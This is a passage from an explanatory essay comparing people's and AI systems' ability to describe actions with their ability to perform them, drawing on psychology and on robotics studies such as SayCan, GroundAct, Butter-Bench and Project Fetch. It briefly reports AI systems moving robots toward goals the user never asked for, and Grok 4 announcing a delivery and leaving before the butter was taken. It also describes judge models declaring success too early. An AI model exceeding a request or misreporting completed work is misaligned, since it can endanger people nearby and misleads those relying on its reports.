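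Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) asked three- to four-year-olds who were still sorting cards by the old rule where the rabbits and the boats went in the new game. Almost all the children pointed to the correct tray. When the experimenter then told them to play the new game, nearly all of them went back to the old rule. Some had sorted only one card in the first game, so a long-practised habit is an unlikely explanation.

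Two further experiments count against the explanation that the children knew what to do but could not control their hands. In one of the 1996 experiments, the trays belonged to Ernie and Big Bird, two puppets from *Sesame Street*, and the children had to keep their hands still and answer by naming the owner. A child who had just answered that rabbits went in Ernie's box in the shape game would then name Big Bird when shown a red rabbit. In a 1999 experiment by Jacques and colleagues, children only watched a puppet sort the cards. They judged the puppet right when it kept to the old rule and wrong when it correctly switched to the new one.

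The children also knew less than their answers suggested. Munakata and Yerys noticed in 2001 that the earlier experiment's question, "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?", was easier than the task because it mentioned only shape, whereas a real card also has a colour. When they asked about the red trucks instead, the children often got the question wrong too, and the gap between knowledge and action disappeared.

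An experiment with younger children has a similar weakness. In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, Zelazo and Reznick (1991) asked children to sort pictures of things found inside or outside the house. Children of 31 and 33½ months could often say whether a snowman belonged inside or outside but did worse at putting the card in the right box, while three-year-olds did equally well at both. A second experiment, with groups of twelve children, indicated that a greater load on memory did not cause the difference. But sorting the card also required children to connect their knowledge of snowmen with a rule about boxes, which answering the question did not.

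Researchers still disagree about why the older children fail to switch. Zelazo and colleagues think the children know both pairs of rules but do not yet combine them under a higher rule, such as "if we are playing by shape, then rabbits go here". Others think the children cannot pull their attention away from colour. Naming the relevant feature does seem to help. In one experiment, 78 per cent of three- to four-year-olds passed when they had to name it on each card before sorting.

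The card-sorting results are therefore weaker evidence of a gap between saying and doing than they first appear. They are better evidence of a gap between reciting a general rule and applying it to a case. Ryle's stupid chess player had this trouble, and it occurs in speech as well as in movement. Language models can fail similarly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure each block several times and then measured it once.

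### Patients who pass the tests and fail the errands

Some adults with brain injuries show a wider gap. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients with damage to the front part of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage.

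Shallice and Burgess then gave the three patients two tests in which they had to do several fairly simple jobs, in any order, within 15 to 30 minutes. One test took place among real shops. All three patients had severe difficulties, typically because they spent too long on one job and neglected the rest. The researchers ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it.

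An intelligence test provides that prompt with every question. The examiner presents each puzzle and waits for the answer before moving on, so the person never has to remember to stop one task and begin another. Somebody with this difficulty could probably write a sensible plan for an afternoon's errands but then stay in the first shop all afternoon. Three unusual patients can't show how common this is, but they do show that high scores on such tests don't guarantee that a person can manage an ordinary half-hour of errands.

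Ideomotor apraxia impairs the ability to carry out learned movements, and usually follows damage to the left side of the brain, often from a stroke. An examiner asks the patient to wave goodbye or show how to use a hammer. The patient understands the request, has the strength to do it and may be able to explain what a hammer is for, but the hand takes the wrong position or moves in the wrong direction.

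Yet many of these patients do much better with a real hammer and nail, or wave without difficulty when a visitor leaves. Miming is a way of describing an action with the hands instead of words. A patient who fails to mime pouring coffee may pour it well enough at breakfast, so an examiner who wants to know how the patient manages at breakfast should not rely on the mime.

### People who crawl and cannot say how

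The opposite gap, being able to do something but not explain how, is easier to find in healthy people. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children to crawl across a room and then explain how they had done it, in words or by moving the limbs of a toy bear. He published the results in *The Grasp of Consciousness*, which appeared in French in 1974.

People normally crawl by moving the right hand with the left knee, then the left hand with the right knee. Piaget asked children to describe how they crawled. The youngest, aged about four, crawled well but tended to say that they moved both hands and then both legs. Children a year or two older often said that they moved the hand and leg on one side and then those on the other. Correct descriptions became common only from about seven or eight. Piaget also asked adult colleagues at a symposium, and reported that the physicists and psychologists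 described the movement correctly, while the logicians and mathematicians gave the tidy but mistaken answer of one side and then the other.

The children had crawled long before they could talk, so a correct description clearly had not guided them. Their wrong answers described an orderly way somebody might crawl, as people do when they reconstruct an action from what seems reasonable. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The children knew that they were crawling across the room, but not the order in which they moved their limbs, which they could have learned by watching themselves.

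In 1980, the neuroscientists Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that patients with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words about as quickly as other people and kept the skill for months, although they remembered little about having practised. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's distinction to describe this result.

The gap appears in both directions. The crawling children could do something they could not describe, which rules out the idea that doing is just the harder part of a single ability. The shoppers with frontal damage make it doubtful that a good description proves the skill. But these cases do not show that the two abilities are unrelated in most people. For example, a healthy adult who explains clearly how to change a tyre has probably changed one.

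### Describing as a skill of its own

Ryle held that putting forward judgements is "just another special activity", which people can do sensibly or foolishly like any other. Giving good advice takes at least three techniques that good conduct does not: the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. A person can therefore be good at either one and bad at the other. Ryle would not have accepted that the writer thinks and the maker acts, because on his account both exercise skill, though at different things.

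Ryle remarks that nobody could define a good chef as one who cites Mrs Beeton's recipes, since a chef's excellence is in the cooking. Isabella Beeton, the Victorian editor whose name became synonymous with recipes, took most of hers from other people's books, but she had a real talent for arranging and explaining them.

Some tasks can be carried out, as well as described, entirely in writing. In a game of chess by post, a player makes a move by writing it down, so a written test measures how well that person plays. Cooking is different, because writing "fry the onions" does not cook them. For tasks like chess by post, the same written record can be used to measure both the plan and the outcome.

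Ryle also suggests how to tell whether someone who talks well about a subject has a working command of it. A person may recite a list of road distances, including the distance from Oxford to Henley. But if they learn how far Nettlebed is from Henley and cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, we would no longer say that they really know the distance from Oxford to Henley. Ryle calls being able to recite a fact the museum kind of possession, and being able to use it the workshop kind. Follow-up questions about a changed kitchen test for the workshop kind.

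But the answers show only what the writer can work out and put into words. It would take experiments to find out how well they predict what the same person would do at the worktop, and the results for people may not hold for machines. Nearly everyone who can explain how to pour from a full jug has done it many times, whereas a language model can learn the explanation from text without ever having poured anything.

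## Why describing a physical action is not performing it

Someone who asks a friend to "put the cup on the shelf" rarely has to say more. A robot given the same instruction still has to work out which cup to take, where it is, whether the arm can reach it, how hard to grip and when to let go. A written plan that includes this instruction as a step leaves all of those decisions to whoever or whatever carries it out.

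### Which cup, and where it is

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that lets a language model control a robot by calling separate programs for looking, moving and grasping. Thea records each object the robot has seen, with a name such as "cup_2", a rough position, a confidence score and the time of the last sighting. If there are three cups on the table and the user wants the red one, the model can call up a stored picture of each cup and check its colour. If it still can't tell which cup the user means, it can ask.

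One word can also stand for several objects. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a robot to pick up the clothes from the floor and put them in a drawer. The planner can't list the steps until the robot has looked at the floor and found, say, a shirt and a pair of jeans.

A language model that edits software has an easier job, because it can read every file exactly and the files stay the same until something changes them. No such exact description of the kitchen exists, so Thea has to build its record from the robot's camera, which takes about 30 images a second, each showing part of the room from one angle. Thea also has to keep the record up to date in case somebody moves the cup.

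The robot also needs an accurate position. A person can find a cup that is "next to the laptop", but a gripper needs its coordinates. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) tested three models that accept images as well as text. The models could not locate objects well enough from the images alone, so the researchers gave them the coordinates. Newer models may do better, but the cup's position must still be measured somehow.

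Suppose the open gripper leaves 1 centimetre to spare on either side of the cup. If errors in the position estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical error) of 5 millimetres, the gripper will fit around the cup about 95 per cent of the time. If the typical error is 1 centimetre, it will fit only about 68 per cent of the time, even though the written instruction is the same.

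### Whether this body can do it now

A robot may be unable to carry out an instruction because the shelf is too high, the cup is too heavy or its gripper is already full. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models detect such limits when the instruction does not mention them. The test is entirely in text, so a model can't fail because of a blurred image or a clumsy robot hand.

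In one example, a model has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50-kilogram spool of cable and a coffee stain. It can lift the mug, but for the spool it has to compare the weight with its lifting limit and call a partner. To remove the stain, it has to pick up a cloth, which adds "clean" to its available actions until it puts the cloth down.

The researchers created 1,500 scenarios with 16,592 tasks and tested 15 models, which had to explore each scenario to find the objects and their properties. The results for ten leading models were:

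| What the model had to do | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a direct command | Put a particular cup on a particular table | 85–97% |
| Notice that it needs a partner | Move a heavy dining table | 78–93% |
| Notice that it needs a tool | Clean a table | 73–90% |
| Compare properties | Move the heaviest cup | 42–78% |
| Combine these with teamwork | Repair a television together | 32–53% |

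The best models noticed a single missing tool or an excessive weight almost as reliably as they followed a direct command. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeded on 95 per cent of direct commands and 91 per cent of the tasks that needed a partner. The models had much more trouble comparing objects or dealing with several requirements at once.

A fuller description of the surroundings sometimes made performance worse. When Wang, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a complete account of each scenario, its success rate on tasks that needed a tool rose from 56 to 84 per cent, because it no longer had to search for the tool. But its success rate on tasks that needed a partner but did not mention one fell from 65 to 43 per cent. They suggest that irrelevant details made it harder for the model to work out whether a task needed a partner.

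They also trained a much smaller model on examples of successful runs. Its success on direct commands rose from under 1 per cent to 76 per cent, but on tasks that needed an unmentioned partner it rose only from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent. The model had learned to produce the right kind of steps but not to recognise when it could not do a task alone.

In these scenarios, the model can look up the spool's weight. A robot in a real workshop would have to estimate the weight or try to lift the spool. The robot would also need information about its own body, so Thea gives its language model a short document listing the robot's reach, cameras and possible movements.

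What a robot can do also changes from moment to moment. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,783 commands that reached the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot could not carry out 855 of them (48 per cent) because it was in the wrong state, such as sitting when told to walk, but anyone who read only the list of commands would have counted all 855 as actions. The commands came from tests designed to provoke unusual behaviour, so the share may be much lower in ordinary use.

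### Conditions that nobody lists

Even if the cup is within reach and light enough to lift, the action can fail for many other reasons. Somebody may have glued the cup to the table, or the shelf may be loose. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed, because someone can always think of another. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In his example, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars that are present, unbroken and the right size for the rowlocks.

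A longer plan helps with the conditions its author thinks of. But the executor would have to check each one, and most checks would waste time, since cups are hardly ever glued to tables. McCarthy proposed that a reasoning program should instead assume that nothing unusual is wrong unless it has evidence otherwise. People seem to do something similar. The instruction then means "put the cup on the shelf unless something prevents it", and the executor has to recognise what would prevent it.

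Tests in text avoid most of this problem because their designers decide which conditions exist. For example, the program that checked plans for delivering packages treated its short list of rules as complete. The scenarios in *GroundAct* contain many more conditions, but people still chose them. The scenarios can show whether a model uses a fact about weight or temperature, but not how it would handle a problem that no designer imagined.

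Thea deals with part of the problem by checking the result. Before a grasp, its language model reads a few conditions, such as whether the object is within reach and the gripper is empty. Afterwards, a separate program checks whether the scene looks as it should. If the cup is still on the table, the program can detect the failure even if nobody had considered that the cup might be glued down.

The description of success can also be incomplete. If it requires only that the cup is on the shelf, a cracked cup will pass. Checking afterward is also too late to prevent harm to the cat.

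### Grip, force and timing

"Put" does not specify how hard to squeeze. Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram cup between two fingers. The cup's weight is about 2.9 newtons, and friction at the two fingers has to support it. The least force each finger must apply is:

force = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger needs about 7.4 newtons, which might be fine for a china cup but crush a paper one. The robot also has to choose one of infinitely many paths to the shelf, keep the cup upright if there is anything in it, and slow down before the cup touches the shelf.

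A plan for lifting a cup could include a clear instruction such as "press with 4 newtons", but whoever writes it has to know how slippery the cup will be when the fingers close. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) explains that this is hard to predict because friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface, materials bend slightly under pressure, and the points of contact keep changing. An error of less than a millimetre can be enough to make someone drop a glass of water.

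The robot also has very little time to correct a mistake. A cup that slips out of the gripper falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and more than a metre in half a second. A language model that takes a second to reply can't tighten the grip in time, so engineers usually use a separate controller for fast corrections. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use large AI models, describes a planner that chooses and revises the intermediate goals while other programs control the movement at the speed it requires. In such a system, the planner's text doesn't include the corrections that keep the cup in the hand.

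### Noticing a slip and knowing when to stop

When a program finishes, the operating system receives a number called an exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. A language model that writes software can run a test, read the error message and try again. Thea's developers point out that the physical world has no equivalent signal. A gripper can close on a cup, on its rim or on empty air, and the robot will carry on unless something detects the difference. A vision-language-action model also produces a continuous stream of movements with no built-in signal that it has finished.

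Thea uses a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the current camera images and a short description of how things should look after the action. It decides whether the action has succeeded, failed or is still in progress. If the action has failed, the judge also gives a reason, for example that the robot stopped too far from the bottle. The first model can then move the robot closer before trying again. The judge doesn't receive the first model's reasoning or any claim of success, because a model is an unreliable judge of its own work.

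Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the judge on 30 successes, 30 failures and 30 actions still in progress, taken from the work of three different robots. It recognised all the successes, 28 of the failures and 26 of the actions in progress, an average of 93.3 per cent. In all six mistakes, it reported success too early. This does more harm than wrongly reporting failure, which may make the robot waste time on another attempt. If the judge wrongly reports that the robot has picked up the cup, the robot will go to the shelf with nothing in its hand.

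### How small errors add up

Suppose clearing the breakfast table takes 20 steps, and a robot gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If success at one step does not affect the others, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

Now suppose the robot notices every failure and tries that step once more. It fails at a step only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 per cent. The plan and the robot's skill at each attempt have not changed, so a measure of the plan would give the same score in both cases.

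This improvement depends on the robot noticing its errors and being able to correct them:

| What happens after a failed attempt | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| The robot never tries again | 36% |
| It notices every failure and tries once more | 95% |
| It notices only half of its failures | 59% |
| It notices every failure, but the second attempt works only half the time | 60% |
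| It notices every failure, but cannot undo a failure at five of the steps | 75% |

In the third row, for example, a step succeeds on the first try 95 per cent of the time, and the robot recovers from a failure in another 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 2.4 per cent, of cases. The chance of success is therefore 97.4 per cent for each step and 59 per cent for all 20. In the fourth row, the failure has made the step harder, perhaps because the gripper has pushed the cup behind the toaster.

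An error can also make later steps harder. A cup left near the edge of the shelf gets in the way of the next one. Robots that learn by imitating people are especially vulnerable to this, because a small mistake can put them in a situation that none of the demonstrations included, where they are more likely to make another. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* identifies this and the inability to recover from errors on the spot as major weaknesses of robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movements.

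The steps may not be independent either. If someone has knocked the camera out of line, the robot may miss every cup, and miss in the same way when it tries again. But if the steps always succeeded or failed together, a robot that was 95 per cent reliable at each step would complete all 20 steps 95 per cent of the time. The 36 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide to what a real robot will do.

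Wang, Wang and colleagues give a formula that allows for a judge who makes mistakes. If p is the chance that one attempt works, α (alpha) is the chance that the judge is right, and k is the number of attempts allowed, then:

chance of success at a step = p × α × (1 − rᵏ) ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the chance that the robot tries again, either because the judge detected a real failure or because it mistook a success for one. It equals p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × α. With p at 0.8, α at 0.93 and up to five attempts, each step succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. A five-step task succeeds 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without a judge. These rates are calculated, not measured. If the judge guesses at random, α is 0.5, and extra attempts never raise the chance of success above p.

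The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The researchers argue that this is cautious, since a robot that has identified why it failed can change its approach. That argument is fair if the robot stopped too far from the cup, but it doesn't apply if the robot broke the cup, and the researchers note that many physical actions can't be undone. By contrast, a language model that writes software can usually restore the old file.

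### Movements that nobody asked for

In many commercial robots, as in Being-0, a language model names the actions and a separate system carries them out. Huang, Li and colleagues tested four robots, two from Unitree, one from AgiBot and one from Booster, to find out how often they move when nobody has asked them to and which part is responsible. The researchers had other language models write remarks and requests that did not ask for any movement, then used cameras and the robots' own logs to record what the robots did. They repeated the promising cases in new sessions.

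Across 44 settings and 133,400 trials, Huang and colleagues identified 1,388 different mismatches between what the user wanted and what the robot did:

- In 78 cases, the language model understood the user, but the next program misread its output. For example, a user asked for a piece of computer code, and the robot treated a line of the code as a command to move.
- In 70 cases, the language model mistook a remark for a request.
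- In 1,240 cases (89 per cent), the language model understood the words but added a goal that the user had not mentioned. A user might mention a street, for example, and the robot would set off as if to go there.

The robot's movement therefore matched its language model's plan in all but 78 of these cases. Checking only whether the movement matched the plan would have missed 94 per cent of the mismatches.

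Almost half of the mismatches came from two robots that the researchers had connected to a planning model they chose themselves, so those mismatches may be weaker evidence about the products as sold. The pattern was much the same in the other 730 mismatches, of which 32 were misread outputs.

The Booster robot comes with several personalities. With the same body and the same list of 19 actions, one produced no mismatches and another produced 140. Changing the text that guides the language model can therefore greatly affect what the body does.

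The study shows that a command can pass correctly from the planner to the body and still produce a movement nobody wanted. Because the researchers were searching for failures, their counts do not show how often an owner would see one. The study also does not measure how often a robot drops a cup that someone asked it to move.

### Moravec's paradox

Computers mastered chess before they mastered putting a cup on a shelf, which seems far easier. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew attention to it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes two desk-sized computers that could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.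 Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the newer example of language models, which can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

Moravec estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. He thought evolution was the cause. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, so large parts of the brain are very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it. We don't notice how hard it is to pick up a cup because nearly everyone can do it.

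The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would compare how hard many different tasks are for people and for computers. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both, and others, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind, so the tasks they do discuss make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for computers, and vice versa. His objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which jobs computers will do next, but it does not explain why moving the chess pieces was so hard for robots.

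Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. He points out that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until computers became much better at it around 2012.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a modified version of the evolutionary explanation. An ability's age alone doesn't explain why it is hard for computers, since animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still exchange information much faster than people do. The ability must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

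Evolution can't have stored the skill of lifting a cup directly in our genes. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's around 100 trillion connections. Erdil concludes that evolution produced a brain that learns such skills efficiently. He expects computers to take over a task sooner if evolution did little to improve people at it and there is plenty of training data.

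### The shortage of movement data

The rival explanation is mainly that robots lack training data. Goldberg cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. To train a robot in the same way, engineers need video and a record of how every motor moved. In August 2025, the largest such collection that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, mostly from people steering robots remotely through tasks such as folding towels. Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, still describe a severe shortage.

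Other sources of data each leave something out. Simulations work well for robots that fly or walk, but they get the friction and contact forces of handling objects slightly wrong, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may drop a real cup. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but recovering the exact movements of their fingers from flat images is very difficult. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025), a doctoral thesis on robots that use touch and robots for rehabilitation, adds that engineers can't simulate some tasks at all, such as those that depend on signals from a person's body. Much of the data they do collect is also empty or irrelevant. A touch sensor on a robot's finger records nothing until the finger touches an object.

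Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has found one way to collect more data. Its machines collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, and the company used the data to improve the machines and also teach them to stack packages. Sorting packages is much less varied than housework, so it is uncertain how far this would help a robot in a kitchen.

If the shortage of data is the main cause of the paradox, robots should become much better at handling objects as engineers collect more varied recordings. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because children learn to put cups on shelves within a few years, from much less data than today's robots seem to need. Evolution may have given children this ability to learn efficiently. Yet they also learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, and language is recent in evolutionary terms.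 Efficient learning isn't specific to movement, so it doesn't by itself explain why computers learned to write about cups before they learned to pick them up. The difference in data explains this better, because libraries and the internet were full of text before anyone trained a language model on it, but hardly anyone had recorded the forces in their fingers while putting away a cup.

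## Robot experiments that score planning and execution apart

In 2022, two groups of researchers scored plans separately from how they were carried out, to tell bad plans from bad execution. One group worked in a simulated house and the other in a real kitchen.

### Good plans that a simulator could not run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave language models the name of a household chore, such as making breakfast, and one worked example of a different chore. Each model replied with a list of steps, and ten people judged whether they would complete the chore. The researchers also ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated house whose occupant can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking, opening and grabbing. A plan runs only if VirtualHome recognises every action and object in it and the steps come in a workable order. For example, the occupant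 can't take milk from a closed fridge.

They used 88 chores and seven simulated houses. GPT-3 and Codex are language models from OpenAI:

| Who or what wrote the plan | Judged correct | VirtualHome could run it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in its own words | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3, with each step translated | 66% | 73% |
| Codex, in its own words | 65% | 18% |
| Codex, with each step translated | 55% | 79% |
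| People | 70% | 100% |

The judges rated GPT-3's plans at least as highly as the human ones, but VirtualHome could run hardly any of GPT-3's. The comparison is a little unfair because the people had to build their plans from a menu of permitted actions, which guaranteed that the plans would run but probably lowered their completeness scores.

A person could have followed many of GPT-3's plans. Someone who reads "open TV" will switch the television on, and someone who reads "microwave the chocolate milk" will open the microwave first. VirtualHome had no microwaving action and could not infer what an instruction meant.

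To get round this, Huang and colleagues used a second language model as a translator. It compared each step GPT-3 wrote with all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allowed, and added the one closest in meaning to the plan before GPT-3 wrote the next step. Far more plans then ran, but the judges rated fewer as correct. Some steps, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, had no single equivalent. Other plans stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked an action they needed.

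A plan that runs may still be useless. VirtualHome could run 39 per cent of the plans from GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, mostly because GPT-2 copied the example it was given instead of writing a plan for the chore.

None of these failures involved movement, because Huang and colleagues assumed that another program could carry out actions such as grabbing a cup. The drop from 78 to 8 per cent therefore comes mainly from translating the planner's words into commands the executor can run. Better translation removed most of the drop without improving GPT-3's planning.

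### A kitchen robot with two scores

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for translation by limiting the language model's choices to skills their robot had learned. These were short actions, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple. The robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper.

Their system, SayCan, does not let the language model write freely. For each skill, it calculates how likely the model would be to give that skill's description as the next step. A second program uses the camera image to estimate whether the skill would work at that moment. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

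score = probability of the description × estimated chance that the skill will succeed now

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has spilled a drink and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the second program estimates a 0.1 chance of picking one up and a 0.9 chance of finding one. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge. SayCan, the method Ahn and colleagues used, then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again, repeating until "done" gets the highest score.

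The second program learned to make these estimates from practice attempts that earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts is also a probability of success. Without the estimates, the share of correct plans fell from 84 to 67 per cent, and from 64 to 18 per cent on instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can.

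Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. Three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for each instruction, regardless of how well the robot performed them. Three people also watched the robot and judged whether it had carried out the instruction. Both judgments required two votes out of three for success. The researchers tested the robot in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in the real kitchen on which the mock one was modeled. They later added 21 instructions involving drawers.

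| Test | Correct plan | Robot succeeded | Successes per 100 correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, with the language model PaLM | 84% | 74% | 88 |
| Mock kitchen, with the language model FLAN | 70% | 61% | 87 |
| Real kitchen, with PaLM | 81% | 60% | 74 |
| Drawer instructions, with PaLM | 100% | 33% | 33 |

The last column is the second score divided by the first, which helps show where the failures came from. It assumes that the robot never succeeded with a wrong plan. Replacing PaLM with the weaker FLAN lowered both scores by about the same amount, and the robot still carried out nearly nine in ten of the correct plans, so the language model explains almost all of that difference. When the robot moved to the real kitchen, the plans were nearly as good, but it carried out fewer of them. With drawers, every plan was right, and the robot's handling of the drawers caused all the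 failures.

The gap could be large even for simple requests. In the real kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 14 of 15 plainly worded instructions, such as moving the rice chips to the far counter, but the robot completed 7.

SayCan's plan score depends on both the language model and the estimates of what the robot can do. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65 per cent of the errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the estimates. The most common error on long tasks was stopping too soon, such as after bringing only one of two objects. SayCan had no separate check on whether a skill had worked. If a sponge slipped out of the gripper, the system could respond only if the next camera image changed the estimates.

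### A robot with a tray and no arms

Another way to isolate the planner is to make the physical work so easy that it can hardly go wrong. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small wheeled robot that carries things on a tray. The robot's own software steers it around obstacles, and people load and unload the tray. The language model chooses commands such as driving a certain distance, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

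Researchers at the company Andon Labs asked the robot to deliver butter in an office. They tested six language models on the whole job and on five parts of it, with five attempts at each. For comparison, three people who had not seen the office or the tasks steered the same robot from a web page, using the same commands.

| Task | Best model's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
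| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. People succeeded with the same wheels, camera and commands, so the robot's body can't explain the difference.

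Some failures were plainly bad decisions. In one run, the robot drove well, but the model Grok 4 sent it back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived, before anyone had taken the butter.

Other attempts began with a sensible idea. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a paper bag contained the butter and tried to get a better view. It turned the robot too far one way, then too far the other, lost track of where it was and gave up. The test counted this as a failure to identify the butter, although the model had suspected the right bag.

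Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent for reaching the kitchen in stages, but this is too generous, and Sharrock and colleagues put the result down to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring walls, and the failed attempts happened to carry the robot round the corner. An examiner who judged only the chosen routes would have given them low marks.

Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training for robots, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27 per cent), compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance could explain the difference, but the result is still some evidence that the extra training did not supply what the models lacked. All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what models could do on the same tasks in late 2026.

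### The robot dog and the beach ball

A language model can control a robot by choosing commands one at a time or by writing a program that controls it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Four could use Anthropic's language model Claude, and the other four had only the internet and each other's help.

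The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks in a day, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest connection method after reading a false claim online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

The team with Claude also gave a clear example of a bad plan carried out well. They told their robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog followed the command exactly, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

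In a second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the programming tasks alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved the commands and told the model when to go on to the next task. Both human teams had completed four of these tasks: reading the camera, reading the laser sensor, writing a program to steer the dog, and tracking its path. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over the four, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on the connection.

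These times measure how quickly the model could write working software for an unfamiliar machine. They are not evidence that it could move the dog's legs, because none of the tasks required it to write a program for that. But they show that connecting a planner to a robot, which had taken the human teams hours, could take minutes by June 2026.

The final task was to write a program that would bring the ball home to a patch of fake grass with nobody steering, and Opus 4.7 failed. Its program could move the dog behind the ball and line it up with the patch, but then could not control where the ball went.

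Fetching the ball needs a closed loop, because a beach ball rarely rolls exactly where the dog pushes it. The program has to notice that the ball has gone off course, work out how the last push caused this, find the ball and adjust the next push. Suppose home is 5 metres away and every push sends the ball 10 degrees to one side. A single long push leaves the ball about 87 centimetres from home. If the dog pushes the ball 1 metre at a time and aims again before each push, the ball ends up about 20 centimetres from home.

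After some practice, people did this well when they steered the dogs with handheld controllers. The team with Claude wrote a program that failed much as Opus 4.7's did. It could find the ball, approach it and move it around, but could not bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked.

The same kind of robot dog could fetch the ball under a person's control or with a better program, so its body was not the obstacle. Opus 4.7 lacked a good enough policy, meaning a rule for turning each new view of the ball into the next push. Because this policy was a piece of text, an expert could in principle have found the weakness by reading it, though testing the dog with a ball was quicker. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely write a successful program with more time and supporting software, but they had not yet shown this.

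### A drone with the wrong map

A program can also fail because it has the wrong picture of the room. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a test in which language models write the software for a drone that has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and scored each in simulation:

- Build a map of the office from video.
- Work out the drone's position on the map.
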